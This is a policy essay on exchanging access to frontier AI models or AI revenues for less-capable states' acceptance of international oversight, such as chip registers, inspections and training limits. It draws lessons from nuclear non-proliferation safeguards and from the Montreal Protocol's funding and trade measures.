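# Trading Access to AI Models and Revenues for International Oversight of Advanced AI

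## What each side would give and get

AI benefit sharing means spreading the gains from artificial intelligence (AI) more widely across countries by sharing the inputs that developers use, access to finished models, or money. Much of the early writing treats it as development aid. It can also be part of a trade in which states that cannot build the most advanced models receive guaranteed access to them, or a share of the revenue from them, and in return accept international oversight of AI activity on their territory.

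Few states can build such models. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, use the term "frontier AI state" for a country that hosts companies developing the most advanced general-purpose models. In January 2025 these were chiefly the United States and China, with firms in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. They class every other country as a less-capable state, a category that includes both Japan and Sierra Leone. In *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how middle powers should buy AI, Leicht writes that the group of frontier developers is unlikely to grow. Frontier development requires capital, energy, chips, talent and enough revenue to pay for the next round. The most ambitious projects elsewhere aim for the computing capacity that the United States had a year earlier.

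A treaty between Washington and Beijing would therefore cover most development of advanced AI, but it would leave gaps. Chips cross borders, and a company that faces a limit at home can rent a data centre abroad. Accidents and attacks can occur wherever people use a model. Trust is also a problem. The central argument for verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot be sure that others are doing the same.

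On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state and government, including those of Bahrain and Sierra Leone, agreed in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, that no single state, company or international organisation can manage these risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but the United States and China did not. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

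Some countries' participation in an agreement matters much more than others'. A Gulf state with large data centres could host a project that another government had banned. A country with a few hundred chips could not, so its signature matters mainly because it might host such a project later.

### What a less-capable state would give

Incident reporting is the lightest obligation in current proposals. The Paris signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI systems, and early signs of serious harm. Guterres also wanted more openness about near misses. Even incident reporting requires an office that can recognise an AI incident, and Guterres described countries' ability to manage AI risks as deeply unequal, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

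A chip register would list the AI chips in a country, their owners and their locations. It covers compute, the chips and computing time that developers need to train and run models. Few companies make advanced chips, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on this to track new chips and prevent smuggling. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that whoever holds the hardware report its computation to both a national agency and a new international one, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

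Inspectors would check whether the register is accurate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that makes one party more confident that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Compute verification means checking where chips are and what their owners use them for. Under the draft treaty, monitors would first find out whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

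Export controls would bar members from passing chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Limits on large training runs would restrict members the most. The draft treaty measures runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. It would allow runs below 10²² FLOP without approval, require monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and prohibit larger runs everywhere, including in frontier AI states. *Keep the Future Human* lets the agency and its members set the limit, which the agency could lower as better algorithms get more from the same computation.

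Most less-capable states give up nothing this year by accepting the training limit, because they have no prospect of a training run on that scale. Their promise not to attempt one is therefore of little value to anyone, except that it also rules out hosting a run for somebody else. The register and inspections are probably a bigger concession, since they open commercial and perhaps military facilities to foreigners.

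Many of these governments also don't share the fears behind the obligations. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop that Stanford researchers held with the Carnegie Endowment, attributes the demand for national control of AI in middle powers and emerging economies mostly to worry about dependence, market concentration and subordination to a superpower. Cyberattacks, biosecurity and rogue AI agents seem remote by comparison. A government that thinks this way will see oversight as a burden it takes on for other people's benefit. Even a government that shares the fears has a reason to stay out, because it can enjoy the safer world without taking on the obligations. The benefits are meant to make joining worth more than free-riding in this way.

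### What it would get

Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for benefit sharing into three groups: speeding up growth in poorer countries, enabling those countries to develop and regulate AI for themselves, and gaining a geopolitical return for the state that shares. Only the last leads naturally to a trade for oversight. Such a trade works through conditionality, which means the recipient gets a benefit only if it meets an obligation. For example, a government that would otherwise ignore a common safety standard adopts it to get access.

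Shared benefits might also make losing an AI race less frightening, so that a trailing state spends less on catching up. But Dennis and colleagues cite modelling in which sharing has the opposite effect, because shared technology narrows the gap and tempts a trailing state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. The motives for sharing benefits also conflict. Someone who supports it to promote national self-determination has good reason to dislike the conditions that make the trade work.

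The benefits could reach recipients by three routes. The first is for a frontier AI state to share the inputs to AI development, which are compute, technical talent, data and knowledge of training methods. Governments could pool compute much as they pool money for particle physics at CERN, and participants in the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of graphics processors. But a single input is of little use on its own. Chips are of little use without engineers, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. Sharing inputs is also the route most likely to produce a new competitor at the frontier, which some recipients would see as the purpose of sharing them.

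Model access, the second route, is the ability to use a model, either through a service its owner controls or by holding a copy. Price is one barrier. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which over a year was at least a fifth of average income in a low-income country. Subsidies, export credit or lower regional prices could make access more affordable, although no leading developer had tried steep regional discounts when Dennis and colleagues wrote.

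The third route is a share of the financial proceeds, which recipients could spend on anything, including clinics and roads. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would pledge to donate part of any future profits above a very high threshold. Under another, a public body would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally. The record of foreign aid gives some reason to doubt that much money would be shared. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7% of national income.

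### How easily the provider can take access back

Forms of model access differ most in their revocability, the ease with which a provider can withdraw a benefit after granting it.

At one end of the range is a monitored service. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can watch how customers use it, filter the answers and end the service at once. Leicht describes the risks for a country that imports AI this way. The supplier may raise prices or hold back the strongest version. It may limit supply when computing power runs short, and no country can stockpile AI capability to prepare for a shortage. It may also cut the country off. Users lost access this way in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone, as Brookings recounted in *Middle power AI agency*.

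A dedicated local deployment puts the model in a secure data centre in the recipient's country, under a long contract. This makes it harder for the provider to throttle access, because the chips are already there. The provider can still refuse to supply the next version, and depending on the contract it may keep technical control of the current one.

The fullest form of access is a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without its maker, and nobody can take the weights back. Open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, give this kind of access to everyone. A copy becomes outdated as newer models come out, and Leicht estimates that open models are about a generation behind the most advanced ones.

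If the provider can stop a service at short notice, it can easily enforce the oversight terms, but it can also cut off access during an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs. If it hands over the model weights instead, the provider bears the risk, since the recipient could take them and then turn the inspectors away. The parties might proceed in small steps that either can undo, but this helps only while each still wants something from the other. According to the Stanford memo, few countries currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and without trust, assurances count for less than mutual leverage.

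Asked at the summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that the buyer's government, too, should be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and called this a condition of the sale. This is unusual in such a trade because it would give a small state some control over models it did not build.

Mottley's demand is close to the boundary between benefit sharing and power sharing. Benefit sharing in the strict sense, such as a grant or a subsidised chatbot, leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged. Power sharing shifts that balance, for example by giving the receiver a frontier model's weights or a veto over its release. The line is blurry because a large enough payment also shifts power if the giver cannot reclaim it. Uppsala University (2026) describes a multinational partnership that would share both benefits and power, giving its members guaranteed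 access to its models and influence over how it trains and controls them.

The oversight a provider can hope to obtain depends partly on whether the other state has a frontier programme to give up. A state that abandons its own programme makes its rival stronger, and then has only the rival's promise that the benefits will continue, so it would be rational for it to hold out for power. Most less-capable states have no frontier programme, so ordinary benefits may be enough to obtain incident reports and a chip register from them. It is harder to predict whether those benefits would also persuade them to accept intrusive inspections.

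### What the offer is worth

How much the recipients want what the frontier AI states have depends on what they can get without joining. A UN scientific panel concluded in November 2026 that countries can also adapt open models or build narrower systems of their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). ORF Middle East, a think tank, judges Chinese open-weight models good enough for most business uses, at a fraction of the price of American ones. China is also a rival supplier. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) describes China's offer to poorer countries alongside the G7's discussion of "trusted partner" access to American models.

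Leicht responds that second-best AI will lose in close competition, above all in cyber defence, where attackers will have near-frontier tools. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lends this some support. It says the next big advance in cyber capability is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China, though siding with either does not guarantee access in a crisis. The two positions are compatible. If open models can handle routine work, guaranteed frontier access is worth taking on obligations for in only a few demanding uses, so those obligations should be modest. A widening gap between open and closed models would justify greater obligations.

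### Who holds the resource

The closest existing name for such trades is access-and-benefit-sharing, a term from biology for an arrangement in which one party supplies a resource, such as a plant or a virus sample, and receives a share of what others make from it. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Introduction on access and benefit-sharing* describes a version in which a company or laboratory first obtains the informed consent of the country that provides the resource, then negotiates terms with it. The country may receive money, such as royalties, or something like research training, according to IPBES's *Access and benefit sharing*.

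In the biological bargains, the poorer states typically hold the resource that others need. In the AI bargain, the richer states hold it, and the poorer ones offer visibility and restraint, which gives them less leverage. A country can stall a vaccine by withholding a rare virus sample, but withholding chip records causes alarm only if the country has enough chips to matter. A country hands over a sample once, but restraint has to continue year after year and a state can break its promise in secret, so the checks and the benefits must continue too. If states receive benefits according to their capacity to cause trouble, they also have a reason to acquire that capacity. The nuclear bargain, in which states accepted inspections in return for civil technology, is closer to AI in this respect.

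Some less-capable states control resources that AI companies need. The Stanford memo lists critical minerals, India's data and Brazil's energy, but adds that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers look elsewhere. Access to large markets is also leverage, and President Emmanuel Macron of France has argued that companies should accept common safety principles before they may sell in them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how technically able middle powers might benefit from distrust between Washington and Beijing by running the audits and certification that neither would accept from the other. A small, poor country with no minerals, no data centres and few customers has little to offer in any of these ways, and the Stanford memo finds the source of its leverage unclear.

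### Five objections

Dennis and colleagues raise five objections to benefit sharing. Each can serve as a question about the bargains states have already tried.

- Is it redundant, because markets and open-weight models would bring the same benefits to a state that signed nothing?
- Is it intractable, because the governments and companies that must pay have little reason to do so and nobody can make them?
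- Does it increase risk, by putting dangerous capabilities into more hands or drawing more competitors into a race?
- Will geopolitics hollow it out, as frontier AI states hold back the very models that recipients most want?
- Can the provider turn it into coercion, first letting a country grow dependent and then demanding concessions that have nothing to do with safety?

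## Nuclear technology in return for inspections

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the largest trade of technology for inspections that states have made. As with AI, the more advanced states held the technology. The treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a weapon before 1967. The other parties renounce nuclear weapons.

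Three articles set out each side's obligations. Under Article III, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits those with the means to share equipment, materials and knowledge, but it doesn't specify a sum of money. Article VI obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. This duty falls mainly on the five nuclear-weapon states.

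Many governments also had a security reason to sign the treaty, since a country is safer if its neighbours have no nuclear weapons. Most signatories could not have built such weapons anyway. The treaty's near-universal membership is therefore weak evidence that countries renounced nuclear weapons in return for technology.

### What an inspected state does

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the main checks. The state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares all the nuclear material on its territory, including its amount and location. It also gives the agency the design of each nuclear facility, so that inspectors know what they should find there.

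Plant operators measure nuclear material as it arrives, moves through the plant and leaves, and a national authority reports the totals to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Inspectors then visit to check these accounts against the plant. They take their own measurements, confirm that the building matches its drawings, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the plant between visits. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 such checks in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

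Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of these procedures. This saves work for both the countries and the IAEA, but the original version of the protocol left the IAEA with too little information to reach conclusions. For 2024, the IAEA reached conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 all had the original version.

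The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish a state itself, but its 35-member board can refer one to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto on the Council.

Iran's case shows how this exchange works in a serious dispute. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, inspectors confirmed violations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive monitoring, and other governments lifted sanctions in return. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Iran then reduced its compliance in stages.

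In June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that same month. A year later the agency still did not know what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. It told Iran that the country could not suspend inspections under any circumstances, according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026). The missing stock included an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, according to Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). That is enough for about ten weapons if enriched further, by the agency's usual measure.

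The agency's head said that the interim accord that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 required inspections. Iran had indicated that key sites would stay closed until it had a final deal and sanctions had ended. In effect, Iran was demanding concessions in return for access that it already had to give under Article III. It also had a recent example of a provider withdrawing benefits from a complying state.

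### What the Additional Protocol adds

Inspectors originally concentrated on the facilities that a state declared, so a government that wanted a bomb could work on it elsewhere. Baker writes that this system repeatedly missed secret facilities, although each of the weapons programmes involved was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. Iraq came close to a bomb while under inspection, and Baker says this failure led governments to strengthen the system.

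The remedy was the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that states can choose to sign. The IAEA's board approved the model text in 1997. A state that adopts it reports on much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take swabs to check for traces of undeclared work. They can also look into a suspicious site without a major political fight. Baker finds no known major failure of the two agreements combined, though few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under them.

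Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna told the IAEA's board that 140 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force by June 2026. The IAEA had counted 138 a year earlier. At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Brazil, Egypt and Iran, which all have substantial nuclear programmes, are among the states without a protocol in force.

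The protocol makes a difference to what inspectors can conclude. In 2024, 137 states had both agreements. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). In another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still looking for signs of undeclared material.

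Many states have held back from the protocol for almost thirty years, probably in part because the treaty had already promised them the benefits. A government that signs the protocol opens more of its industry to foreigners and receives nothing beyond what Article IV already gave it. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, defends this position on principle. Its *Safeguards* (2025) says that voluntary measures must not become legal obligations, and that extra measures must not affect the rights of states that have already renounced nuclear weapons.

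### What the states with technology provided

The promised help comes mainly through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which pays for training, equipment and expert advice. Much of it goes to radiotherapy, crop breeding and water management. According to a 2024 paper by the Vienna Group of Ten, a caucus of Western states, 146 countries have taken part, 35 of them among the world's least developed.

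The sums are small compared with the billions that one large power reactor costs. Governments contribute voluntarily towards an annual target, and by the end of October 2025 the fund had reached €70.6 million, or 72.1% of the target, according to AllMind AI's summary of an agency report. That implies a full target of about €98 million, or roughly €670,000 for each of the 146 countries. The agency proposed 452 projects for 2026 and 2027 while members were about €135 million behind on their dues.

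The programme is also poorly suited to making help conditional. Countries qualify by belonging to the IAEA, so Pakistan receives help although it never joined the treaty. The board can withhold projects, and in 2007 it froze or restricted 22 of Iran's 55, but only after the Security Council had imposed sanctions.

Reactors and fuel come through deals with individual supplier countries, which set much stricter conditions. US law requires a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before major nuclear exports. The buyer accepts permanent safeguards on its imports and must return them if it tests a nuclear weapon and the US asks for them back. It also needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material. Both processes have civilian uses but can also produce the explosive material for a bomb. The United Arab Emirates gave up both in 2009 to get its agreement. Some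 suppliers also require buyers to adopt the Additional Protocol, a practice that Hiroshima Prefecture's 2026 report on disarmament lists under appropriate export controls.

Suppliers coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. The test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule that a buyer must place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. This gave India access to the civilian market even though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons. The exemption made joining the treaty look like a bad deal to states that had renounced nuclear weapons to get the same access.

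The IAEA's fuel bank was meant to make supply more dependable. A country that relies on imported fuel can lose it in a political dispute, which gives it a defensible reason to build its own enrichment plant. Since 2019 the agency has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough for one full load of a large reactor. Several governments and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation, provided $150 million. If a state's supply fails and it cannot buy fuel elsewhere, it can buy this uranium at the market price, provided it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no unresolved case before the board. The IAEA's director general, rather than the supplier that cut the state off, decides whether it meets these criteria.

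No country drew on the bank in its first five years. That could mean either that the market works or that the guarantee reassures buyers. The bank's single reactor load would meet little of the demand if a major supplier cut off several countries at once.

### Did civilian help spread weapons?

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) tests whether civilian nuclear help spread the weapons that the exchange was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann compared more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, with countries' later weapons activity. Countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help trains people and lowers the cost of a bomb, which makes building one more tempting to a leader who feels threatened. He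 found the effect even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help first, so its ambition could explain the agreements. Controlling for security threats deals with part of this problem, but no dataset records what a leader privately intended. Counting agreements is also crude, since a training agreement and a reactor sale can each count as one. In a 2010 reply in the same journal, Christoph Bluth stressed how many recipients of civilian help never sought weapons.

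Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) focuses on narrower, "sensitive" assistance, meaning weapon designs, bomb-usable material, and enrichment or reprocessing plants. Kroenig found that states receiving this assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, separates the IAEA's technical cooperation on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps that produce and handle reactor fuel) from its other technical cooperation. After 1972, states that received fuel-cycle help were significantly more likely to pursue weapons. This is uncomfortable for the treaty's defenders because the IAEA ran both these projects and the inspections. But very few states have pursued weapons since 1972, so the result depends on a handful of cases.

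In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than other states to seek or acquire nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000. Miller accepts that such programmes add technical capacity, but argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and that countries dependent on imported reactors and fuel have more to lose from sanctions.

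These findings can be reconciled, because Miller studied energy programmes and Fuhrmann studied foreign assistance. A country may gain skills from its suppliers while becoming more exposed to their pressure. The narrower claim about help with enrichment, reprocessing and other parts of the fuel cycle seems the most reliable, because that work leads most directly to the material for a bomb. The evidence that supplying radiotherapy machines contributes to proliferation is much weaker.

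### The complaint that Article IV was under-delivered

Developing countries have long said that they kept their side of the exchange and did not get what they were promised. Indonesia repeated this complaint on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement in New York in May 2026. The movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) objects to "undue restrictions" on nuclear exports to developing countries and asks for a larger technical cooperation fund so that the agency can carry out unfunded projects. It also claims a sovereign right to the full national fuel cycle and urges caution over fuel-supply guarantees, presumably because members fear that suppliers would use a guarantee to argue against letting other countries enrich uranium.

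The bloc's complaint about money is broadly fair, because a target of €98 million is very little for what it calls part of a "grand bargain". However, donors never owed a fixed amount, and the shortfall in October 2025 may have shrunk by the end of the year. The bloc is also right that suppliers added conditions the treaty does not contain. It argued in its 2025 paper that Article III inspections exist to provide the assurance that makes trade safe, so a state that accepts them should face no further limits.

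Basic inspections did not provide enough assurance, as Iraq showed. The right in Article IV also applies only if a state keeps its promise not to acquire weapons. Brown and Kaplow's results suggest that suppliers should have withheld the technology they were most reluctant to share. If suppliers had shared as much as the beneficiaries thought Article IV promised, they would probably have spread the means to make weapons. They could have been much more generous with medicine, agriculture and fuel without running that risk.

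### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties review the treaty every five years. Their latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate obstacle was a paragraph stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected this language and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected facilities.

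The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft to a decision. Elbahtimy points out in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this spared both governments having to block it publicly. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that an attempt to save only the paragraphs on improving the review process also failed, because Russia, China and Iran opposed it.

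By then few delegations had much enthusiasm for the text. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Later drafts omitted a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which had expired that February. They also omitted the principle that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Before the parties agreed to that extension in 1995, states without nuclear weapons could have threatened to let the treaty lapse.

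*A Broken Bargain*, a commentary from the London think tank BASIC, argues that the treaty's parts now operate as separate demands and that only one side is showing restraint. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters after the conference that the legal obligations remained in force, but that the five nuclear-weapon states were wrong to expect others to honour theirs while neglecting disarmament. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

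Elbahtimy argues that the failures do affect the treaty's daily work, because a treaty also depends on its members' continued political support. So far, though, routine inspections have held up better than the conferences, and by the 2026 conference only North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the treaty. The damage is easier to see where the agency needs something new from its members. A government that thinks the five have broken their promise can keep its existing agreement but decline the Additional Protocol.

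### What carries over to AI

The basic method of declarations, accounts and visits could also work for AI chips. Baker thinks the main foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to ones that nuclear negotiators managed, if researchers first develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, so a register of data centres would have a precedent. Baker also expected governments to accept less cost and inconvenience for AI, because in 2023 they gave its risks a lower priority. Some proposals take the nuclear system as a model, including the scheme for halting large training runs in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

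Baker advises starting with a limited inspection system whose powers can expand quickly. The history of the Additional Protocol is a good reason to write those powers into the first agreement. If governments receive permanent access to models in return for light inspections, they will have little reason to accept stricter ones later. If the benefits instead came up for renewal, both sides would keep some leverage.

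Research on nuclear assistance suggests that deals should favour sharing the use of AI over sharing the means of making it. A hosted model is a little like reactor fuel, because the customer can use it without learning to produce it. Chips, training methods and expert staff are closer to an enrichment plant. Recipients that want to build their own AI industries would object to this division, much as the Non-Aligned Movement objects to limits on enrichment.

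But AI models would be harder than reactor fuel to share safely and to inspect. Low-enriched fuel cannot produce a nuclear explosion, whereas a model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker as well as a defender. Inspectors can also weigh uranium to see whether any is missing, but no such check would reveal that a model had been copied, because the original stays in place.

A fuel bank for AI would also be harder to stock, because models don't stay useful for decades as uranium does, so any guarantee would have to cover future models. The bank would need an independent body to decide when a customer qualifies, as the IAEA's director general does, and enough computing power to serve customers if their access is cut off.

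The frontier AI states would have to accept limits too. The five nuclear-weapon states promised disarmament without a timetable, and more than fifty years later, other governments still cite that promise whenever the five ask for more inspections. An AI agreement that inspected Brazil's data centres but left American and Chinese training runs to a future negotiation would invite the same complaint from the start.

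## The ozone treaty: funding for compliance and trade limits on non-members

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, ties benefits to obligations much more tightly than the nuclear treaty does. Rich members pay poorer members' extra costs of complying, in stages as those countries cut their use of the controlled chemicals. Members also refuse to trade these chemicals with non-members.

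The treaty's first targets were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-flammable gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on earth from ultraviolet light. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, and nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a healthier ozone layer. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), this makes the layer a classic public good, so countries have an incentive to free-ride.

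Developing countries had an especially good reason to do so. They used few CFCs, and the replacements cost more. They also took little part in the early negotiations. But their emissions were likely to grow as their demand for refrigerators rose.

### Deadlines, money and trade

The first concession to developing countries was extra time. Rich countries originally had to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998, and the parties later tightened this to a near-total phase-out by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of controlled substances per person got a ten-year grace period, and under the revised schedule they had until 2010 to eliminate CFCs. Rich countries' factories could exceed their own limits by up to 15% to supply these developing countries, which gave them less reason to build new plants. All countries had to reach the same end point, with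 rich countries going first. The five nuclear-weapon states never accepted a comparable arrangement.

Members can also tighten the schedule for a chemical that the treaty already covers. Such an "adjustment" binds every member six months after they adopt it, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

In 1990, members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries contribute according to the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget. The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra amount a country spends because it complies, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had promised this money.

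The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out the trade limits. From the start of 1990, members had to stop importing the original controlled substances from non-members. Developing-country members had to stop exporting them to non-members from 1993. Another provision dealt with products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

The treaty also changed how exports to non-members were counted. It defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to non-members. Those exports therefore used up part of the exporting country's own allowance, which gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customer countries to join.

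### One payment, from data to verification

The Multilateral Fund's agreement with China shows how the payments work. It covers hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), less damaging replacements for CFCs that the treaty also phases out. Under the *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee*, China agreed to cut its HCFC consumption by 10%, from a starting point of 18,865 ODP tonnes to 16,979 by 2015. An ODP tonne is a tonne weighted by how much ozone the chemical can destroy.

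China submitted a plan for each industry that used HCFCs. The Fund's Executive Committee then agreed in principle to pay $270 million between 2011 and 2015, mostly through UN agencies and the World Bank. The plan for room air conditioners, for example, received $75 million, and China committed to converting at least 18 production lines to hydrocarbon refrigerants.

China had to meet several conditions before each later stage of funding:

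- It had kept within its consumption limit in every year for which data were due, and an independent body had verified this.
- It had an enforceable system of licences and quotas for HCFC imports, production and exports.
- Where a plan involved refitting factories, inspectors had checked a random sample of at least 5% of the converted production lines.
- It had made significant progress with the earlier work, had spent more than 20% of the previous instalment, and had submitted a plan for the next year.

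If China missed a target, it lost its right to the next instalment until it had caught up. The committee could also deduct $160 for every ODP kilogram above the limit. That was about twice what the Fund was paying China to eliminate a kilogram, which was roughly $80 ($270 million for about 3,386 ODP tonnes).

The arrangement had weak points. The schedule put $127 million, almost half the money, in 2011, two years before the first consumption limit took effect. Some early payment was unavoidable because factories need new equipment before they can stop using the old chemical, but paying so much early left the committee with less to withhold later. The World Bank chose the body that verified China's total consumption, but it had some interest in a favourable result because it also ran the $73 million plan for polyurethane foam.

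### What members paid and how well they complied

According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, members pledged $5.14 billion from 1991 to 2025, of which the Fund approved $4.49 billion and disbursed $3.90 billion. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. The pledges average about $147 million a year, which is not vastly more than the nuclear agency seeks for technical cooperation. The ozone money probably achieved more because it paid for a defined task and stopped if a country failed to do it.

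Members renew the Fund's budget every three years. Each budget from 1994 to 2023 was between $450 million and $573 million, and the 2024–2026 budget rose to $965 million, according to the Multilateral Fund. In Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, the Ozone Secretariat reported. Only $360 million of this was new money, and the rest was left over from earlier budgets. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

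Slow spending made it easier to argue for a smaller sum. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, the United States had said repeatedly at talks a year earlier that the previous renewal was too high and that the committee would probably approve little more than half of it. The *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) instead called the underspending a missed opportunity and urged the committee to fund more ambitious work.

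Compliance has been very good by the standards of international treaties. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, and developing countries as a group are ahead of schedule on HCFCs. A 2016 amendment, also agreed in Kigali, extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone. Almost all parties have met their first targets for these gases, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Lapses still occur, and in November 2025 members adopted nine decisions under the treaty's non-compliance procedure, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

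### Did the trade limits do the work?

The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade limits much of the credit in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). A country that stays out while others join still benefits from the healthier ozone layer. Without trade limits, it may also attract the factories that members' rules drive away, which economists call leakage. The trade limits remove that second advantage and impose a loss, because the country can no longer buy CFCs from members or sell them refrigerators that contain CFCs.

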